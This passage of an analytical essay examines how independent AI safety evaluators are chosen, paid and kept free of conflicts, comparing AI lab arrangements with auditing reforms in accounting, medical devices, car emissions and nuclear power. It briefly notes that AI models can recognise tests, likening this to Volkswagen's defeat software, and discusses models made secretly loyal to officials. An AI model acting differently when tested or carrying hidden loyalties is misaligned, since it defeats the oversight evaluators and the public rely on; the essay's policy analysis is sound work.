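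Goodfire's job looks more like consulting. It will examine the models' internal workings to help OpenAI monitor and correct their training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Turning down that much money would show some independence, but a firm is in an awkward position to criticise a client that may still want to buy it. The work could make OpenAI's models safer, but it shouldn't count as an outside check.

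Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the pilots fall short of Altman's promise of employee-like access. Transluce also says that its access in its own pilot is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI presents the pilots as fulfilling a different commitment, under an accord with the White House. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, so the narrow terms may be temporary. Starting small is sensible when neither side has done this before, as long as nobody treats the first reports as a full examination of the company.

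### Whether employees can speak freely

An evaluator who works inside a company can talk to the staff, who may know about problems that nobody has reported to outsiders, as some of Boeing's engineers did after the failed simulator test.

On 9 October 2026, a few weeks before it announced its assessors, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reported both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a breach of trust and said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It said the firings were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety.

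Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, and he said talking to METR was his job. His account and OpenAI's could both be at least partly true, since an employee could have good reasons to talk to an evaluator and still share something the rules forbid. Without seeing the messages, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI acted fairly.

Even if the firings were justified, they could discourage other employees from speaking freely to evaluators. An engineer who isn't sure what she may tell an evaluator now has a strong reason to say less. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had already made people less willing to disagree openly about safety. A company that wants its staff to be frank with evaluators could give employees written rules about what they may share and promise not to punish honest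 mistakes.

OpenAI's terms bar Apollo Research from publishing information based on what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it some other way. This protects the company from rumours and employees' mistakes. But if there is no other evidence, it also lets OpenAI keep a true and damaging statement out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo Research is then allowed to say that OpenAI declined and explain how that limits its conclusions, so readers at least know that something is missing.

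### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

Evaluators have tried to agree on minimum terms so that companies can't choose whoever asks for the least. Eight organisations, including METR, Transluce and the research institute RAND, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Its standard, AEF-1, sets out operating conditions for independent evaluations and includes a checklist that evaluators can publish with their reports. Items on it include whether the company controlled the evaluator's organisation or finances, whether the evaluators or their close family hold shares, and whether any of the evaluators also work for the company or its direct competitors. METR used AEF-1 for its report on the four companies, and Transluce plans to use it at OpenAI.

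The AI Evaluator Forum went further in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 people, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The signatories want every leading AI company to take in several evaluators with different expertise and give them the same access as its own senior risk assessors, including private conversations with staff. They also want evaluators to control what they write and be able to go straight to the company's board. Under their proposal, companies could redact material only to protect things such as intellectual property, privacy and security, and only within a limited time. Funding should continue even if the findings are unflattering.

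The signatories also say that evaluators should not have other significant commercial business with the leading AI companies. They published the letter the same day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, which clearly doesn't meet this condition. The OpenAI pilots fail a different condition, since Transluce has far less access than a senior employee. METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closest to meeting the conditions. Its redactions may even be allowed, because the letter lets companies protect intellectual property, and a company can describe almost any detail of its research as intellectual property. The condition on redactions would be more useful if someone other than the company decided which ones were justified.

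Many of the signatories run or work for evaluation organisations, and a ban on other business would keep large consulting firms out of their field. The ban may still be justified, since the evidence from garages and factory audits also suggests that outside business makes inspectors more lenient. But the signatories' interest in the ban is a reason to ask people who don't sell or perform evaluations to settle the final rules.

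The letter protects evaluators from retaliation but doesn't mention employees who talk to them. After the OpenAI dismissals, that looks like a serious omission.

### Conflicts the checklist doesn't catch

Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who has criticised the forum on his blog, argues that AEF-1 misses several obvious conflicts. The checklist covers whether evaluators currently work for the company, but not whether they used to or hope to. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that one of the people who worked on METR's November assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR still accurately recorded "No" on the question about simultaneous employment.

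Bak-Coleman gives other examples. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to the report that covered OpenAI. The checklist published with that report doesn't mention his old job. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on how AI persuades people, and later helped write a Transluce report that evaluated one of OpenAI's models. Scientific journals usually ask about recent ties as well as current ones. PNAS, for example, counts any competing interest from the previous 48 months.

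Talks about a job are the most serious of these cases, because an evaluator who wants to work for a company has a personal reason to please it. Former employees are harder to judge. They may be loyal to their old colleagues or have left on bad terms, but they often understand the company better than anyone else available. Excluding them all would leave few people able to do the work, but asking about the past four years would do no harm.

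METR disclosed the job talks in its published report, so its practice was stricter than the checklist. The test in its conflict-of-interest policy is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. By that test, taking the evaluator off the work once the talks began would have been better. Disclosure lets readers discount the result, but they can't tell by how much, and the experiments on advisers suggest that people are bad at such discounting.

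AEF-1 also requires an evaluator to disclose an AI company's investment in it, but doesn't rule out control by a competitor of the company being evaluated. Anthropic, for instance, invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The open letter is stricter and would bar any leading AI company from owning or governing an embedded evaluator, though not necessarily from holding a small stake in one.

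Bak-Coleman's broadest criticism concerns donors. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces links between wealthy people who invest in AI companies, the charities they fund, and the evaluators those charities support. Staff also move between all three. He asks whether the public would trust an evaluator of oil companies if its funders had made their money in oil. Donors may have given their shares to charity, and former employees may have sold theirs, but he thinks the overall structure would still make people doubt the evaluators.

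He is right that refusing a company's fee doesn't make an evaluator independent of the industry. But his evidence is about relationships and doesn't show that a donor changed a finding. Donors might also want different findings, since one with shares in an AI company might like to see its rivals criticised, while one who fears AI might prefer alarming reports about every company. METR's published criticisms of Anthropic are some evidence against the simplest worry, that evaluators protect the companies their donors invest in.

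Philanthropy is still an unreliable way to fund work that may have to continue for decades, because a few donors can end the funding whenever they like. An industry-wide levy, which Brundage and colleagues list among the alternatives, would free evaluators from depending on donors or individual clients for money. But it wouldn't guarantee access, because a company that disliked METR's reports could still decline to invite it back.

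## Rules that try to keep auditors independent

The AI Evaluator Forum can't make anyone accept its conditions. In older industries, legislatures have imposed similar rules, usually after a scandal. Most of these laws leave the client-pays model in place and try to limit the damage it does.

### Bans on consulting and rotation of partners

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. The act bars an accounting firm from selling most kinds of consulting to a listed company that it audits, including bookkeeping, valuations and the design of accounting software. The firm may still sell tax advice if the company's audit committee, a group of independent directors, approves it in advance. The committee, not the managers, also hires the auditor and sets its fee.

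Non-audit fees from audit clients fell sharply after the ban. It is less clear whether the ban improved audits, because the evidence that consulting had harmed them was weak. The big accounting firms still sell consulting to companies they don't audit.

The Act also requires the partner who leads an audit to hand over to a colleague after five years. Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang studied this kind of rotation in China, where they could see the corrections that auditors demanded before companies published their accounts. In 2014 they reported that auditors demanded more corrections in the departing partner's last year and the new partner's first. A departing partner has a good reason to correct errors before a successor reads the files.

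But the new partner works for the same firm, which still wants to keep the client. The EU therefore makes listed companies change audit firms, usually after ten years, though member states can allow 20 if the company invites competing bids. American regulators considered a similar rule in 2011 and dropped it after opposition in Congress. Changing firms would be especially hard for AI companies, because few auditors understand their systems.

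An older American rule, which forbids auditors to have direct business relationships with the companies they audit, is more relevant to Accenture's work at Anthropic. In the 1990s Ernst & Young audited the software company PeopleSoft while its consultants made money installing PeopleSoft's products for other businesses. In 2004 an SEC judge barred the firm for six months from taking on new audit clients that were publicly listed, although the SEC hadn't alleged that the audits were wrong. A similar rule for AI would forbid Accenture to evaluate Claude while also selling it.

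### Surprise visits to medical device makers

TÜV Rheinland always gave PIP notice of its visits. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, requires notified bodies to visit makers of medium- and high-risk devices without notice at least once every five years. They must also test samples to check that the products match the approved design. A test of the gel would have had a good chance of exposing PIP. But a manufacturer could still cheat for years before the first surprise visit.

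The regulation also makes it harder to shop for a lenient auditor. A manufacturer can apply to only one notified body at a time for the same assessment, and must disclose earlier refusals and any application it withdrew before a decision. A lead auditor generally can't audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row.

Notified bodies now face stricter supervision. National authorities used to approve them largely on their own, but experts from the European Commission and other member states now join the inspections. About 20 notified bodies had qualified when the regulation took effect, compared with roughly 80 a decade earlier. Manufacturers waited so long for assessments that in 2023 the EU extended its deadlines to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for others. Many devices are still sold under old certificates, so it is too early to say whether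 the stricter rules have made patients safer.

For some of the riskiest devices, the notified body must send its assessment of the clinical evidence to experts appointed by the European Commission. The notified body can reject their advice but has to explain why. Because the manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, this expert review is the closest the regulation comes to independent technical review.

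### Re-testing cars after the Volkswagen fraud

In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that could recognise an official emissions test. The software used signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

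Even an honest laboratory would have passed these cars, because they met the emissions limits during its tests. Researchers at West Virginia University, funded by the non-profit International Council on Clean Transportation, discovered the high emissions by attaching instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. In 2014 they reported that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. California's regulator then ran its own tests, and Volkswagen confessed after the authorities threatened not to approve its next diesel models.

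European carmakers could choose which country's authority approved a model, and the approval was valid throughout the EU. They also paid the private organisations that carried out many of the tests. EU Regulation 2018/858, in force since September 2020, requires governments to check cars again after approval. Each country must test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 it registered the year before, with a minimum of five. The European Commission can also do its own tests and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle.

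Seventy tests can check far more than seventy cars, because thousands of cars share the same design and one test can expose a fault in all of them. In the earlier calculation, re-testing raises p, the chance that a false pass comes to light, but doesn't change q, the chance that an honest auditor loses the client. The European Commission proposed in 2016 to end direct payments from carmakers to testing organisations, but the final regulation didn't end them.

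Repeating the laboratory test would not have exposed Volkswagen's fraud, because the cars' software recognised the test. The EU has since added emissions tests on the road, which are harder for software to recognise. AI models can sometimes recognise tests too, so a regulator that re-tests models would need to vary its methods and look at how the models behave in ordinary use.

### Laboratories that belong to the manufacturer

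Mattel and other companies recalled millions of toys in 2007, many of them because of lead paint. The next year Congress required manufacturers to have children's products tested by laboratories that the Consumer Product Safety Commission accepts. But a manufacturer can use its own laboratory if the commission agrees that the laboratory will protect consumers at least as well as an outside one. Mattel won approval for its own laboratories in 2009.

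Such a laboratory needs procedures to protect its results from interference by the parent company. It must immediately tell the commission about any attempt to hide or influence a result, and its staff must be able to report such attempts in confidence. The law also forbids undue influence on laboratories that the manufacturer doesn't own.

A duty like this might have helped at Boeing, where no rule required the company's representatives to pass their concerns to the regulator. But employees who report pressure still have to accuse their own employer, and many won't. A manager also doesn't need to interfere with a particular test if everyone knows which results help people get promoted. The arrangement is easier to defend for lead paint than for software, because the commission can buy a toy in a shop and test it again.

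### Changing who assigns and pays the auditor

The reform in Gujarat, where researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central pool, went further than any of these laws. In 2010 Congress told the SEC to study a similar system for credit ratings, in which a public board would assign agencies to rate certain complex investments. The SEC published its study in 2012 and held a public discussion the next year, but never set up the system.

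A body that assigns auditors needs someone who can judge the quality of their work. Auditors who get their work from a rota have less reason to improve, and a body that can't tell good audits from bad ones may keep assigning incompetent auditors.

When a levy funds auditors, their income doesn't depend on any particular finding. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, collects most of its budget in fees from the companies it regulates. A power company that dislikes an inspection can't withhold the fee or hire a different inspector, but it can still lobby Congress to cut the regulator's budget.

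Insurers have a different motive, because they lose money when a product they insure fails. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company has inspected the boilers it insures since the 1860s. In 2002 the accounting professor Joshua Ronen proposed a similar arrangement for company accounts, in which an insurer would cover investors against false accounts and would choose and pay the auditor. The proposal has not been widely adopted.

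Insurance works best when accidents are frequent enough to price and small enough to pay for. An AI catastrophe could cause damage far greater than the insurer's assets, so the insurer would have too little reason to prevent it. Some insurers have also asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks from their policies, and an insurer that doesn't cover a risk has no reason to pay anyone to look for it. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle those requests quickly and to require AI companies that sell to governments to have explicit cover.

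### An inspector for the auditors

Before 2002, American accounting firms reviewed each other's work. Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a favourable review that became public in January 2002, a month after Enron's bankruptcy. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act replaced this system with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the largest audit firms every year and can fine them or ban them from auditing listed companies. The SEC supervises the board, and a levy mainly on listed companies pays for it.

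The board's inspectors found serious gaps in the evidence behind 46% of the audits they examined in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The figures for the four largest firms were 26% and 20%. These gaps don't mean the accounts were wrong. The average audit is probably better than those inspected, because inspectors often choose risky ones.

Some of the best evidence that inspections help comes from foreign companies listed in the United States. Several countries, including China, used to bar the board from inspecting their auditors. In 2016 Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors that the board could inspect with those it couldn't. The auditors it could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might not survive and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. The two groups worked in different countries, so inspection may not explain the whole difference.

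Inspectors can also become too close to the firms they inspect. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board planned to inspect. One source had left the board to work for KPMG, and another was hoping to get a job there. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019 for this and for cheating on internal training exams.

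The board also keeps much of what it learns secret. Its inspection reports don't name a firm's clients, and it keeps its criticisms of the firm's quality controls private if the firm fixes the problems within a year. The chance to avoid public criticism gives firms a reason to improve, but a company choosing an auditor can't see everything the inspectors found.

Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit "auditor of auditors" for AI, which would use government-approved standards and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. This would help most against auditors who skip work, because an inspector can see from the files whether they did it. It would help less when auditors do all the work but misjudge the danger, unless the inspectors understood AI at least as well as the auditors. The inspectors would also have to read the AI companies' secrets to check the auditors' reasoning.

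### Suing a negligent auditor

Lawsuits can raise L, the amount an auditor loses when a false pass comes to light. In 2018 a judge ordered the accounting firm PwC to pay $625 million for failing to detect a fraud at Colonial Bank, which had collapsed in 2009. PwC later settled for $335 million.

People injured by a certified product usually have a weaker claim against the auditor because they didn't hire it. Courts have sometimes let them sue anyway. In 1969 a California appeals court let a woman sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* magazine after she slipped in new shoes that carried the magazine's seal of approval. In cases brought by women with PIP implants, German and French courts ruled differently about the same auditor.

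The EU requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance, since a small auditor may go bankrupt before paying damages in full. But fear of lawsuits can encourage box-ticking or make auditors refuse to examine the most dangerous products. Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting auditors from some legal claims if they act in good faith and follow best practice. Such protection should be narrow, or the victims of a careless audit could have nobody to sue.

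### AI audit rules and proposals in December 2026

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but following it helps companies show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search early enough and can't find a suitable evaluator. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives companies a reason not to search very hard.

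The AI Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, when the company's documents aren't enough to determine whether the company is obeying the law. This is a much stronger check than the outside tests under the code of practice, because the company can't choose or refuse the experts.

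The United States has relied on promises from companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed a two-page accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers that the companies agreed to set up: internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator to assess them, and an independent board committee to oversee everything.

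Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. The accord also doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would benefit from rules that favour established auditors, but she is right that the accord leaves these terms undefined, so a company could keep its promise by hiring the firm that designed its controls to audit them.

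In early December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month. They have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards in place, so they will choose their auditors before anyone knows what the auditors will measure. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a shared, industry-run organisation that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which American brokers fund and the SEC supervises. A shared body would prevent a company from dropping a strict tester, but if the companies controlled its budget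 and board, they could make it lenient towards all of them.

Several proposals would have the government license private firms, often called independent verification organisations, to check AI developers. California's SB 813, a bill that was introduced in 2025 and stalled, is an early example. Under the bill, developers could have volunteered for certification by a licensed firm, which would have given them a defence against some lawsuits over harm their models caused.

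That reward would have made developers more willing to be checked, but also more eager to find a lenient certifier. If several certifiers competed for the same few developers, they might become more lenient, like the New York garages that passed more cars when they had rivals nearby. CDT warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress in July 2026, seven weeks after publishing the draft it was based on (*Congress moves at tech pace*). According to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Act covered developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Commerce Department would license the verification organisations. The earlier draft would have funded the regulator with $100 million a year from 2027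 to 2029, plus fees from the verification organisations and large developers. It would also have let the regulator pay technical experts more than normal government salaries.

Trahan has since revised the bill, and there are now two stronger proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Like FRONTIER, it relies on independent verification organisations for the testing. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before anyone uses them, even internally. None of the three was law in early December, and most of SAFE's measures would take 18 months to start.

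| Rule or proposal | Who checks, and who chooses them | Who pays | Who sees secrets | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Outside evaluators that the developer chooses | Usually the developer | The evaluators, and the EU's AI Office through the developer's reports | The developer publishes summaries where needed |
| White House accord | An outside auditor that the company hires | The company | No set rule | No set rule; the auditor reports to a board committee |
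| California's SB 813 (stalled) | A state-approved private body that the developer chooses | The developer | The private body | The private body reports to the state |
| FRONTIER | Private organisations with a government licence | – | The verification organisation | Trade secrets could stay out of public versions |
| MONITOR | Independent verification organisations | – | The verification organisation | – |
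| SAFE AI | Government evaluators | Probably the government | The evaluators inside the company | – |

The dashes mark very important points that Hashim and colleagues' comparison doesn't cover. A licence can keep out incompetent firms, but the licensed ones will still compete to please developers if the developers choose and pay them. The regulator's power to block a model would help only if the auditors reported the danger.

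### AI Assurance Levels and the question of payment

Two honest audits can also justify very different amounts of trust, depending on how much the auditor had to accept without checking. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show readers this difference. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly judge one system. At the higher levels, they assume less and examine the whole company, including its security and how it makes decisions.

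| Level | What it involves | When Brundage and colleagues would use it |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, relying heavily on the company | Now, for developers of advanced AI generally |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, and a broader look at its risks | Soon, for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions and a fuller examination of the company | After more research and trials |
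| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out serious deception by the company | After more research and trials |

For example, an auditor at the lowest level might have to accept the company's word that the model it tested is the one customers use. An auditor at the highest level would have to be able to show that the company hadn't switched models. Most of the secure methods for doing this have been tried only on small systems, which is one reason AAL-4 isn't feasible yet.

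The levels would make it harder for a company to present a quick test as a full audit. But they measure how deeply the auditor looked, and a conflict of interest can bias a deep audit too. Brundage and colleagues therefore add safeguards such as standard contract terms and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. They also propose that audit findings expire automatically when the facts behind them change. An AI company may update a model within days of an audit, so an old certificate is more misleading for a model than for a boiler.

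The paper also calls for urgent work on alternatives to having clients pay their auditors, but doesn't yet recommend one because of a lack of evidence. This caution is justified, because the Gujarat experiment didn't test a change in payment on its own, and nobody has tested having insurers pay for audits of advanced AI. Two of the paper's authors work for a company that insures AI systems, so its attention to insurance deserves some scepticism, although it doesn't recommend payment by insurers over the other alternatives.

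The evidence for having clients pay their auditors is no better than the evidence for the alternatives, so a lack of evidence is not a good reason to keep client payment by default. A government could start by assigning and paying auditors for some companies while keeping the present system for others. A separate team could then repeat parts of the audits in both groups. The comparison would be rough because there are so few AI companies, but regulators would still learn something from it.

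### Whether a public body would do better

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and many other organisations asked the Senate in September for government safety standards and compulsory, independent audits. A public body with legal powers would solve the problem METR still has at Anthropic, where the company can stop inviting it.

But a legal power is of little use to an agency that can't keep up with its work. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a framework under which a government centre would have to evaluate models before release but couldn't block them. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. Such a rule gives companies a reason to hope the evaluator is short of staff. A better rule would delay the release until the evaluation is finished. A slow agency could then hold up a harmless model for months,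 so it would need enough money and well-paid experts.

Public bodies can be secretive too. In June 2026 Trump ordered officials to write a framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced AI models. They finished it by 1 August, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that even the leading AI companies hadn't seen the details before a briefing that month. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked for the framework's release. There seems to be little reason to keep the rules of the review secret, though there may be good reasons to keep some tests secret.

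The most serious objection to government review is that a government also buys from the companies it reviews and bargains with them. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman point out that in 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies. The executive branch also controls export licences for AI chips and can bring competition cases. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman worry that officials might want a model to be secretly loyal to them. The agencies that test models all belong to the executive branch, so they would have little reason to look for loyalty to their own leaders. A company might even add such a loyalty without being asked, hoping to win contracts.

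This argument is strong for political loyalty but weaker for most other dangers. A military that uses a company's models has good reason to find out whether they can be hacked. But an agency that depends on a model may not want to hear that it should stop using the model, and officials who want their country to lead in AI may be reluctant to delay a release.

The US Congress reduced a conflict of this kind in nuclear power. From 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics said it put promotion first, and in 1974 Congress split the agency and gave safety regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The people who checked reactors no longer had to promote them, though political pressure remained.

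The American nuclear regulator also has a standing panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. Since 1957 the law has required the committee to review applications for new reactors and make its reports public. The regulator appoints and pays the members, so a power company can't replace one who asks awkward questions. In 1966 the committee's concern that a melting core could break through a reactor's containment helped push the regulator to demand better emergency cooling. The committee can only advise, which limits its power but also means it has no contracts or licences to bargain with.

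Dillingham and colleagues propose something similar for AI. A technical team under Congress would test the models government offices use and publish its results where possible. Members of Congress have their own party loyalties and donors, so the team would need secure funding and experts whom a new majority couldn't easily dismiss. But the team wouldn't buy the models or award the contracts, and it could look for hidden loyalties that an agency under the president would have the least reason to find.

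A public body can leave routine tests to private laboratories, as happens with radios and toys, while public experts repeat a sample and examine the hardest design questions. The private firms would then know that someone they couldn't choose might redo their work. This arrangement would still need protection from political pressure. In Germany, where the authorities failed to catch Volkswagen's cheating, the state of Lower Saxony owned a fifth of the company's voting shares.
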